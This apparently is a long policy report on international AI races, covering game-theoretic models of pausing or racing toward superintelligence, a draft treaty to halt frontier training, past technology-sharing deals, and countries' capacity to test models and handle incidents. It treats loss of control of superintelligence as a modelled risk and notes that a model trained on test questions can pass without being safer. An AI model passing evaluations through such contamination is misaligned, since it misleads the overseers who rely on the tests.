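When Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1, W = 1 and C = 2, the leader wins 88% of the time and the laggard 12% if both states pause or both race. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's odds of winning increase about 4.5-fold, which raises its chance of winning to 38%.

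A reckless win is worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 2 = 0.55 on average, a little over half as much as a careful one. Losing to a racing rival is worth −0.30, because the loser shares the risk of ruin and gets nothing if the rival succeeds. Losing to a careful rival is worth 0. These values give the following expected payoffs.

| Choices | Leader's payoff | Laggard's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.88 | 0.12 |
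| Leader pauses, laggard races | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Leader races, laggard pauses | 0.53 | −0.26 |
| Both race | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing, whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and racing would add a 15% risk of disaster. The laggard does better by racing, whatever the leader does, because it would otherwise probably lose and has little to protect. So the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The chance of losing control is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both race and zero if both pause.

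The result changes with C, the harm from losing control. With the same gap in ability, both states race if C is below about 1.4 (Preemption) and both pause if it is above about 3.6 (Safe Harmony). Another outcome, Trust, appears when the two are closer in ability. If they are exactly equal and C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each prefers to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

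So a competitor with a realistic chance of winning is most tempted to race when the leader pauses or slows down, unless it is very afraid of losing control.

Sharing the winner's gains reduces the temptation to race. In the worked case, the laggard would pause if coming second to a careful leader were worth slightly more than a third of winning (W below about 0.66). A believable promise to share the benefits of superintelligence could therefore weaken the laggard's incentive to race, which a pause alone would not do, although the loser would have to trust a state that had just become far more powerful.

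#### Do people who are behind take more risks?

Experimental evidence on this is limited. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by one step and an unsafe choice by one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

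Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. The effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the researchers looked for it only after the data had failed to support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. An opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round predicted unsafe play more strongly and consistently.

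If governments behave like players in a short game, which they may not, a leader's pause would tempt a laggard to race by giving it a chance to catch up, but the leader's example would also encourage it to be careful.

#### How long catching up would take

Roussel and colleagues treat the contest as a single decision, so the gap in their model does not shrink during a pause. Gan (2026) models the passage of time in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In his model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion (learning from what the leader has already done). The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion.

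If the leader stops completely, this follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy and must rely more on its own work. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what any country can do.

The same equations imply that a country that did no frontier research could, by imitation, get very close to a frontier that stood still, but never reach or pass it. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so the gap would halve every six and a half months, and about 8% of it would be left after two years. In practice, most importing countries would learn more slowly than the close rival Gan had in mind, because they have fewer engineers and computers.

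### What is left for a country that cannot race

In both games, either player could win, but most countries could not. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the first superintelligence project would need so many resources that only rich states that control AI companies, data centres and chip plants could attempt it. A one-year pause by the United States would not allow Kenya or Barbados to overtake it.

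The sharing version offers these countries very little. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares because it fears that the laggard will overtake it or cause accidents. A country with no research programme can do neither, so the leader has neither reason to share with it. Such a country is most like the distant laggard in the model, which stays out of the race and receives nothing. A leader might still help it out of generosity or to win an ally, but not in exchange for restraint.

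A pause by the leader is valuable to such a country for another reason. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, a state with almost no chance of winning gets 1 − W if the leader pauses and 0.85(1 − W) − 0.15C if the leader races. The pause is therefore worth

0.15(1 − W + C)

With W = 1 and C = 2, that comes to 0.30. The gain comes from avoiding a 15% chance of catastrophe and having a 15% better chance of enjoying whatever benefits spread from a safe winner, and it does not depend on catching up.

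The country's own choice hardly matters by comparison. If the capability gap is five times as large as in the worked case (Δ = 1), racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's payoff by about 0.00007. Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out the cost of research, so this country would still race in it, but any realistic cost would deter it. The country gives up almost nothing by holding back, and for the same reason its restraint barely benefits anyone else.

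A country that does not build frontier AI also remains exposed even if the winner of the race is careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could turn international relations from anarchy, where no state stands above the others, into hierarchy. Bystanders would be part of that hierarchy too, and a pause that only made the winner more careful would not prevent it.

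A sharing deal between the two front-runners might not help everyone else either. Stafford and Trager calculate welfare only for the two states involved. They note that third parties could lose from a deal that delayed useful technology, and that humanity might be better off with a complete ban on research into the most dangerous technologies.

#### The countries in between

It is harder to say whether the hope of catching up would lead middle powers to restraint or racing. Countries such as France, Canada, Japan and South Korea might build a programme strong enough to worry the leaders in AI by pooling their efforts, as in Yoshua Bengio's plan. In Stafford and Trager's terms, this would give them something to trade, since the leaders might then share discoveries if the programme agreed to stop short of the most dangerous work.

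But gaining that bargaining power means joining the race first. Roussel and colleagues expect that pausing would be rational in fewer situations if there were more players. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead has a large effect on who wins, and that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. A joint programme that came close to the leaders could therefore make them hurry. If negotiations then failed, the middle powers would have increased a danger to which they are fully exposed.

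Some people also doubt the effort would succeed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites a critic, Leicht, who considers the drive for AI sovereignty a miscalibrated reflex that leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery". If he is right, such a programme could be expensive and still not frighten the leaders into a deal.

### A halt that binds everyone

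A halt that binds only the leaders would give others the best chance to catch up, so the leaders are unlikely to keep it going. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. It also estimates that if the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

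Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence built with current methods a threat to human survival. On that view, a French or Emirati superintelligence would be as dangerous as an American one. Their draft treaty would therefore bind every country and last until developers could proceed safely, possibly for decades.

#### What an ordinary member could still do

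The draft measures training in basic calculations, or operations. Its main limits for an ordinary member are as follows.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No approval or report needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
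| Further training of models that predate the treaty | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Running a cluster larger than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared and monitored facility |
| Buying AI chips from another member | Presumption of approval |
| Buying equipment to make AI chips | Only if every member of the Executive Council agrees |
| Research into better general training methods or AI chips | Supervised or banned |

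The Executive Council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. It could invite other countries to its discussions or admit them as members.

Treaty members could still run existing AI services and research particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs. In a post about countries outside the treaty, MIRI also proposes that members get access to shared computing clusters and that richer members give poorer ones technical help.

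A country could not catch up by staying out. Members would refuse to sell it AI chips and could ban imports of its AI services. If it moved towards superintelligence anyway, they could impose sanctions, then disrupt its project with cyberattacks, and finally seize or disable its hardware. A country that joined and later wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters.

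#### The case that a halt would let others catch up

Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The limit on new training is low enough to make that plausible. They estimate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 chips would need about 12 days and would cost roughly $31 million at the draft's 2025 prices.

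Many middle powers could afford that, even with the added cost of a building, electricity and staff. A company in California could spend a thousand times as much and still not be allowed to train anything larger. Money would therefore matter much less for new models than it does now, and a good team in Seoul or São Paulo could train models up to the permitted limit.

The treaty would also create more opportunities for countries that concentrate on narrow systems. A Kenyan group that built a better tool for detecting crop disease would no longer have to worry that next year's general-purpose model would make the tool obsolete.

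#### The case that a halt would fix the ranking

The limit applies to new training, and the leaders already have their models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Their owners could keep running them, but nobody else could train a model on the same scale. A ban on research into better training methods would also stop a poorer competitor from catching up by inventing one.

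Open-weight models would not close the gap either, because they keep up only while their developers train large new models, and the treaty would require those developers to stop too. Unless the owners of the closed models published their weights, a country that relied on downloads would stay about as far behind as it is now.

The hardware rules favour the leaders even more clearly. If India wanted Dutch machines to build its own AI chip industry, the United States and China would both have to agree, even if India and the Netherlands were members. Scher and colleagues are stricter about this equipment than about chips because a country might join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. That concern is reasonable, but the rule would also let two powers decide which country could become a third. Dutch, Korean and Taiwanese companies would have to restrict research on better AI chips, an important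 source of their countries' influence.

#### What a halt could promise

The two readings rank countries by different things. Countries would become more equal in the size of the new models they could train, but not in the systems they already owned, their supply of chips or their power to change the rules. A government that defines catching up as training its own models would gain something, while one that wants independence from the United States and China would lose a good deal.

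For a country that trains no large models, a halt mainly stops the gap from growing. That is a smaller benefit than catching up, but the treaty could provide it without relying on anyone's generosity. It would also give hospitals and ministries time to strengthen their defences, because attackers would no longer get a more capable model every few months. But existing models would still be dangerous. Scher and colleagues warn that if a system capable of catastrophic harm exists before the halt, governments will have to control how people run it as well as what they train. Importing countries would then lose access to some existing models too.

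The ranking could also change when the pause ended. In Gan's model, the follower's computing power keeps growing during a pause shared by both countries, although neither improves its models. A follower that secretly resumed development would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. A rich country that bought many chips during the pause could therefore restart in a much stronger position, while Rwanda would restart about where it stopped.

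The same growth makes the agreement harder to maintain. In Gan's example, the leader has less and less time to respond to cheating, and after about 19 months the burden of the monitoring needed to deter it outweighs the agreement's benefits for at least one side. The draft treaty would let the Executive Council limit the world's yearly production of AI chips to prevent such a build-up. If the United States and China used that power to keep the halt stable, they would also limit the main way a middle power could gain on them during the halt.

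## What happened when other technologies were shared in return for restraint?

Governments have traded technology, money or medicine for restraint several times since the 1950s, so the AI proposals can draw on past cases as well as game theory. Four are similar enough to be useful: nuclear power, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, greenhouse gases and dangerous viruses. In each, some countries asked others to hold back or hand something over, and promised something in return. It is fairly clear whether they kept their promises, but harder to tell whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because a country that did what was asked might have done so anyway.

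### Reactors in return for renouncing the bomb

Hymans (2011) traces the exchange of nuclear technology for restraint back to 1953, when US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, a programme to help other countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes. The United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training, and recipients promised to use them peacefully.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, required much more. Every member except the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had to give up nuclear weapons for good and accept IAEA inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

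The first American and Soviet draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not offer civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager's case study describes how other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". Some of these countries mattered a great deal because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within ten years. The superpowers began revising the text in 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968 only after they had added guarantees on civilian technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of their Goldilocks effect, because these countries were close enough to a bomb to worry the superpowers but far enough from one to want the help.

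The treaty's guarantees are weaker than they sound. According to Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, several countries proposed amendments that would have named specific technologies and obliged suppliers to provide fuel, but the amendments failed. The United States also made clear that Article IV would not compel anyone to supply anything. Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the treaty was not a bargain at all, because the United States had not committed itself to helping members and was willing to help some non-members.

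Countries did receive help, however. Goodman, who worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years, reports that the IAEA's annual spending on assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024. That is about 50% more than rising prices, population and IAEA membership can explain. Much of the assistance involves using radiation to treat cancer or control insect pests, which is useful to countries that will never build a nuclear power station. Help with nuclear fuel has tended to go to richer members, and a country's closeness to the United States has affected what it receives.

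The treaty also promised disarmament but set no date, and the nuclear powers have been much slower to deliver it. Nine countries still had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). After India's nuclear tests in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, accused the nuclear powers of "nuclear apartheid" for keeping weapons they forbade to others. The resentment also affects new offers. When President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 to guarantee reactor fuel to countries that gave up making their own, some suspected a plan to take away their rights.

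Members review the treaty about every five years, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time running. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the latest failure to a deadlock over Iran.

#### Did the offer bring countries in?

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with the help of civilian technology from abroad, most big suppliers began to demand that customers join non-proliferation agreements. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) examines how individual governments decided whether to join, and concludes that nuclear technology was an effective inducement. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt all joined partly to get it from Western suppliers. Such case studies can show that officials cared about the offer, but not how many countries would have joined without it, since alliances and security guarantees also gave countries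 reasons to renounce the bomb.

The condition has since weakened. *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* (Perkovich, 2010) recounts how the United States and India persuaded other governments between 2005 and 2008 to change rules that had denied India nuclear trade. India, a large market, gained access to that trade without ever having signed the NPT. Customers can also turn to another supplier. Egypt refused to accept the IAEA's stricter inspection agreement, the Additional Protocol, but still arranged Russian and Chinese help for its reactor at El Dabaa, according to Gibbons (2021).

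#### Did the help spread the bomb?

The shared technology could also help a country build weapons. Fuhrmann (2009) tested this in *Spreading Temptation*, using more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. The result held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

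Fuhrmann gives two examples in *Iran's Nuclear Program*. India got the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test from a civilian reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor when the two were allies, and between 1988 and 1992 Iran used material from it in secret experiments on extracting plutonium.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of help, which earlier studies had left out. They found that countries receiving IAEA assistance with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps that make and reprocess reactor fuel, were more likely to seek weapons. This is awkward for the treaty because the agency that carries out the inspections was also providing the help.

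Miller (2017) studied power stations instead of agreements in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, and reached a different conclusion. Between 1954 and 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.25% for a country without one. Including reactors under construction reverses the comparison, to 0.51% against 0.20%. But countries that build reactors are also richer and more industrial. Miller found no statistically significant effect in nine statistical models, most of which allowed for such differences.

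He suggests two reasons. A public energy programme attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a hidden weapons programme easier to find. It also makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions. When he wrote, thirty-one countries ran nuclear power stations but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most had to rely on imports that suppliers could cut off.

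Fuhrmann's and Miller's findings conflict less than they seem to. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed a nuclear power agreement but never started building a power station, so the two studies cover different groups. Some countries may also have sought civilian agreements because they already wanted a bomb, which would make the help look more harmful than it was. Miller's tests have the opposite weakness. Only 17 countries sought weapons in his period, so the tests could easily miss a real effect. Hymans even argues that civilian cooperation often holds back a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

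Stafford and Trager point out that Fuhrmann also found NPT members were less likely to start weapons programmes. The most likely explanation is that the technology gave some countries a better chance of building a bomb, but the treaty and dependence on imported fuel gave most of them reasons not to try. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build a bomb have done so.

### Ozone: money and trade together

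Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs, and later amendments banned them.

The protocol required poorer countries to make the same cuts as rich ones, but later. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year could delay its cuts by ten years. Under the final schedule, rich countries stopped using CFCs by 1996, while developing countries froze their use in 1999, halved it by 2005 and stopped in 2010.

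China and India, with more than a third of the world's people, stayed out because they thought a delay was not enough. They wanted help with the cost of replacing equipment. In London in June 1990, rich countries agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover the extra costs of switching. It would have $160 million for its first three years, or $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

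The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also agreed to ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. These rules put pressure on non-members because the treaty could take effect only when countries with two-thirds of world CFC use had ratified it, so the biggest markets were members from the beginning.

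The money and the trade limits came at nearly the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, though not everyone faced both equally.

| | Money from the Fund | Exposure to trade limits | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, including $150 million to close CFC production | Moderate, since it made its own CFCs | Joined in June 1991 and ended most production in 2007 |
| India | Yes, including $82 million to close CFC production | Moderate, for the same reason | Joined in June 1992 and ended most production in 2008 |
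| South Korea | Did not rely on it | High, as an exporter of cars and appliances | Joined in February 1992 |
| Taiwan | None | High, as an exporter of electronics and appliances | Could not join, but met the rich countries' 1996 deadline |

Taiwan is the clearest evidence that trade pressure worked. It was not allowed to join and received neither money nor extra time, yet it kept to the strictest schedule because members could treat a non-member as a member if it obeyed the rules. South Korea's case supports the same conclusion.

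Money probably mattered more for China and India. Both had made it a condition of joining, and both joined within two years of getting it. Trade pressure may also have influenced India, which joined six months before the export ban began and would otherwise have lost foreign customers for its chemicals. The money also affected how quickly both countries acted after joining. The Fund paid for CFC plant closures in yearly instalments, after auditors checked that production had fallen, and both countries finished ahead of the 2010 deadline.

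The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has cost little. Governments have paid it more than $4 billion since 1991, and its largest budget so far is $965 million, for 2024 to 2026. By 2009 every UN member had joined the protocol. Joining was easier because chemical companies had developed substitutes, which let countries keep using refrigerators without the ozone-depleting chemicals.

There was some cheating. After 1996, smugglers brought cheap CFCs into rich countries from places that could still make them legally. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They had detected the violation by measuring the air, without factory inspections, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell quickly.

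### Climate: a promise with no owner

Climate negotiators had the ozone agreement as a model, but they produced a much weaker agreement. In the UN climate convention of 1992, countries accepted "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle that also appears in debates about AI. Rich countries were to cut emissions first and pay to help poorer ones. Countries also acknowledged in the convention that what developing countries did would depend on whether they received money and technology from rich ones.

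The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets only for industrial countries. This satisfied poorer countries, but five months earlier the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that bound the United States and spared developing countries, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Canada later withdrew. The protocol didn't limit the growth of emissions in countries without targets, and China, which was one of them, became the world's largest emitter.

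Payments under the Kyoto Protocol could change behaviour, though not always as intended. Rich countries could meet part of their targets by paying for emissions cuts abroad. Factories in China and India earned credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when they make a refrigerant. The credits were worth far more than the destruction cost, so some plants had a reason to make extra refrigerant to have more waste to destroy. The EU stopped accepting those credits in 2013.

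At Copenhagen in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, in return for "meaningful mitigation actions" and openness about results. By the OECD's count, they mobilised $83.3 billion in 2020, $89.6 billion in 2021 and $115.9 billion in 2022. They therefore met the target two years late, after falling about $27 billion short across 2020 and 2021. Most of the public money came as loans.

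No country had agreed to pay a specific share of the $100 billion, so no government had clearly broken a commitment when the total fell short. The Multilateral Fund, by contrast, gives each contributor an assessed share, and contributors replenish the fund every three years.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 dropped Kyoto's division between developed and developing countries and asked every country to set its own target. Many developing countries set two targets, one of them conditional on foreign support. Indonesia's 2022 plan offered to cut emissions by about 32% below their expected level on its own, or by 43% with support. The difference roughly measures how much further Indonesia could cut emissions in return for support. But the expected level is Indonesia's own forecast, and a forecast that was too high would make both targets easier to meet.

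There is little evidence that climate finance changed national policy. Prices seem to have had more effect. The cost of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s. Although no treaty called for it, Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, mostly because grid electricity was expensive and Chinese panels were cheap.

Some donors have tried more specific deals. In 2021 the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU offered South Africa $8.5 billion to help it move away from coal. The United States pulled out in March 2025, after a change of president. This kind of change, a "type shift", also threatens promises of access to AI.

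### Viruses in return for vaccines

In the pandemic case, the less powerful country holds something the others need. Vaccine makers and public health laboratories want samples of a new virus, or its genetic sequence, as soon as possible. The country where the virus appears may then be unable to buy the vaccine.

In the winter of 2006–07, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization's network because it had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, which Indonesians might not be able to afford. Its refusal led WHO members to agree on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under the framework, companies that use the flu network pay towards its costs and promise WHO a share of their output in a pandemic, often around a tenth. No flu pandemic has occurred since, so nobody knows whether the companies,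 or the governments of the countries where their factories are, would honor that promise.

The framework did not cover coronaviruses. On 11 January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19. Companies began designing vaccines within days and had no obligation to share them. COVAX, an international scheme for buying and distributing vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach its first billion until mid-January 2022. Rich countries had bought much of the early supply, and in spring 2021 India, whose largest vaccine manufacturer was a main supplier to COVAX, held back exports to deal with its own epidemic. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten Africans had completed a first course of vaccination.

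Sharing could even harm the country that did it. When scientists in South Africa and Botswana reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments banned flights from southern Africa within days. Yet laboratories around the world kept publishing sequences throughout the pandemic, which suggests that scientists and health ministries had their own reasons for sharing, such as getting help identifying variants.

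WHO members tried to write a better exchange into the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. Participating companies would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and medicines they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. In return, they would get pathogen samples and sequences through a shared system.

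An annex is supposed to settle how that system works, but it is unfinished. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they complete it, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). They missed the original deadline of May 2026. In September they were still discussing which pathogens to cover, what laboratories and sequence databases would have to do, and who would sit on an advisory group, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reported on 13 November that members now aim to put the text to the Assembly in May 2027.

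Even a finished annex would have a large gap. The United States, home of Pfizer and Moderna, left WHO in January 2026.

### Which of these cases resembles AI?

Four features help to explain why the exchanges turned out so differently. The table adds AI for comparison.

| | Can suppliers withhold the good? | Can others see compliance? | Can recipients get it elsewhere? | Is the shared technology dangerous? |
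|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Reactors and fuel, yes | At declared sites, mostly | Increasingly, from Russia and China | Yes |
| Ozone | Money and trade, yes | Yes, even from air samples | Hardly, once the big markets joined | No |
| Climate | Money, yes; cheap solar panels, no | Emissions, roughly | Yes, for the technology | No |
| Pandemics | Vaccines, yes; published sequences, no | Partly, since outbreaks can be hidden | Hardly, early in a pandemic | Pathogen samples, yes; vaccines, no |
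| AI | Chips and online access, yes; published weights, no | Testing rules, yes; secret training, poorly | Open-weight models, some months behind | Yes, at the frontier |

The ozone agreement is the most successful case, but it is probably the worst guide to an exchange of frontier AI. The Fund paid for safer refrigerators, which nobody could turn into a weapon, and the banned product had a good replacement. Narrow AI systems might be a similar replacement for many ordinary uses, but a country that wanted a highly capable general system would have to go without it.

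The ten-year delay would also work poorly for AI. Ozone damage adds up from many small sources, so letting countries that used few ozone-depleting chemicals continue for a while did little harm. But an AI developer could move one very large project to a single country with a later deadline. Extra time is much safer for duties such as incident reporting or testing medical software, because a country that is slow to adopt them mostly endangers itself.

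The protocol's trade limits are a more useful precedent. They worked because the main producers and markets had already joined, whereas neither the United States nor China signed the AI appeals of autumn 2026. The EU could still refuse to buy untested models, as Macron has suggested. That would put pressure on developers but give Kenya or Brazil little reason to adopt their own safety measures.

Nuclear power is the closest match to frontier AI in danger and number of suppliers. It also shows that the form of help matters. Imported fuel rods keep a power station running without teaching the customer to enrich uranium, and the supplier can stop sending them. Online access to a closed model similarly lets a country use AI without learning to build it, and the supplier can cut it off. Training engineers and supplying large numbers of chips is closer to the help that Fuhrmann, and Brown and Kaplow,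 linked to weapons programmes.

AI may be harder to inspect than nuclear reactors. Reactors are large and fixed, and inspectors know roughly what to look for. But Miller notes that most countries that developed gas centrifuges, the compact machines that enrich uranium, did so undetected. Today's largest training runs resemble reactors because they need huge buildings and a great deal of electricity, but as dangerous training gets cheaper, it will become harder to detect, as centrifuges are.

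Climate finance mainly shows the risk of writing the offer badly. An AI fund that announced a large total without setting how much each contributor owes could fall short in the same way. Yearly instalments for a named project would at least make it obvious who had failed to deliver. Pakistan bought its solar panels on the market with no conditions, much as many countries already get open-weight models.

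Countries that import AI could bargain with what they have to offer, as Indonesia did in the pandemic case. Developers and foreign testing institutes may want reports of how a model failed in a Nairobi hospital, or a set of medical questions in Tigrinya, but a government can bargain with these only before it hands them over. Indonesia got an agreement because it stopped sending samples. A health ministry could bargain more gently by asking for early access to the corrected model in the contract in which it agrees to report faults.

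## Do these countries have the capacity to carry out the measures?

Most safety measures require people, equipment and legal powers that many governments lack, though how much they lack depends on the measure. For example, a ministry that promises to report a model's faults can do so only if somebody in the country can find them.

| Duty | What it needs | Latest count of who has it |
|---|---|---|
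| Testing an imported model | Access to the model, specialists, computing power, test questions in local languages | Nine countries and the EU belong to the international network of AI testing institutes |
| Handling an AI-related cyber incident | A response team with legal powers, a reporting law, contacts abroad | 145 states had a national team in August 2025, though many of these teams are weak |
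| Policing chips and data centres | Customs officers who recognise the goods, inspectors, a register of large sites | No public count |

### Testing an imported model

Anyone can buy access to a public chatbot and test how it handles medical questions in Swahili. Testing what the model can do with its safeguards off, or what an unreleased model can do, requires access that only the developer can give. So far, developers have voluntarily given this access to a few governments.

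Trade law can also limit what regulators can do. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that digital trade agreements increasingly protect companies from having to disclose source code and algorithms, which can stop regulators from auditing them. The African free trade area's digital protocol is an exception because it lets regulators inspect algorithms when the public interest requires it.

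Computing power is very unevenly spread across countries. In July 2026 Guterres said that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%, according to Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. This imbalance matters much less for testing than for training. Testers can use closed models online, where they run on the developer's computers, and can rent the dozen or so chips that a large open-weight model needs.

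Specialists are harder to find. Few governments could assemble a team like the one that built AISI's hardest hacking test. The World Bank reports that the Alan Turing Institute found gaps even in Britain, where regulators of health, finance, competition and communications all lacked AI-specific knowledge and skills.

Most countries with specialist testing bodies belong to one network, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, according to UK AISI (2026). Kenya is the only member in Africa and the only one that is not rich. India and China have set up similar bodies but are not members.

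In late 2025, the UK government announced that the network had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Members compare and improve evaluation methods. As a member, Kenya therefore has a say in how institutes test models, but membership doesn't oblige developers to give Kenyan testers early access to their models.

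Poor countries are best placed to supply the test questions in local languages. The number they need depends on how rare an error has to be. If a model answers n independent questions without a mistake, a tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly

3/n

If a model answered 300 test questions without an error, that would suggest an error rate below 1%, and it would take 3,000 to suggest a rate below 0.1%. A country that wanted evidence of a rate below 1% for four uses in each of five languages would need 6,000 questions, and native speakers who know medicine or law would have to write and check them. The result would apply only to the version of the model that the country tested, and only if the questions resembled those that users ask.

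Developers are helping to collect language data. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation announced a coalition of 60 partners, including Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation, to make AI work better in under-represented languages, according to AP's *Bill Gates pushes for smart use of AI*. The data should improve the models, but a health ministry would have to keep its test questions out of the shared data, because a model trained on the questions can pass the test without being any safer for patients.

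### Handling an incident

If hackers use an AI model to break into a tax authority, the national incident response team has to coordinate the response. Without formal arrangements, it has to rely on what banks and ministries choose to tell it. *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), a brief for the UN's disarmament research institute, recommends a legal framework that strengthens the team's authority to request information. The brief draws on interviews and surveys with members of twelve such teams.

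The team also needs contacts abroad before anything goes wrong, because in a crisis people share information first with those they already trust. These relationships can end when one employee changes jobs, and some teams answer a foreign request for help only when the attack is spreading to their own networks.

A country responding to an attack that used AI also needs to contact the model's developer. If the model is closed, the developer may have records of what the attackers asked it to do, which the country's own investigators can't see. According to the World Bank, hackers used Anthropic's Claude against Mexican government agencies in December 2025 and stole 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico already had a national incident response team, so having one is weak evidence that a country can protect itself.

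#### The figure of 500 against six

Before the Bridgetown summit, Gill cited the *World Development Report 2026* in saying that high-income countries had 500 incident response teams and low-income countries only six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

The World Bank reports that high-income countries host more than 500 incident response teams, while only six low-income countries have a team that belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a global association. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts teams and the other counts countries. A rich country can have dozens of teams, since banks, universities and telecoms companies run their own, and a poor country can have a team that has never joined FIRST. The figures come from an earlier World Bank note, *Digital First Responders*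 (de Salins and Collett, 2024), so they are at least two years old.

Dominioni and Hinkel list 145 states that had a national team in August 2025. At least ten are low-income countries, including Malawi, Mozambique, Rwanda and Uganda. The list also includes Sierra Leone, one of four countries for which the World Bank's *Trust by Design* (2026) reports results from the Bank's help with national teams. The share of countries with a national team was 96% in Europe, 87% in Asia, 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania.

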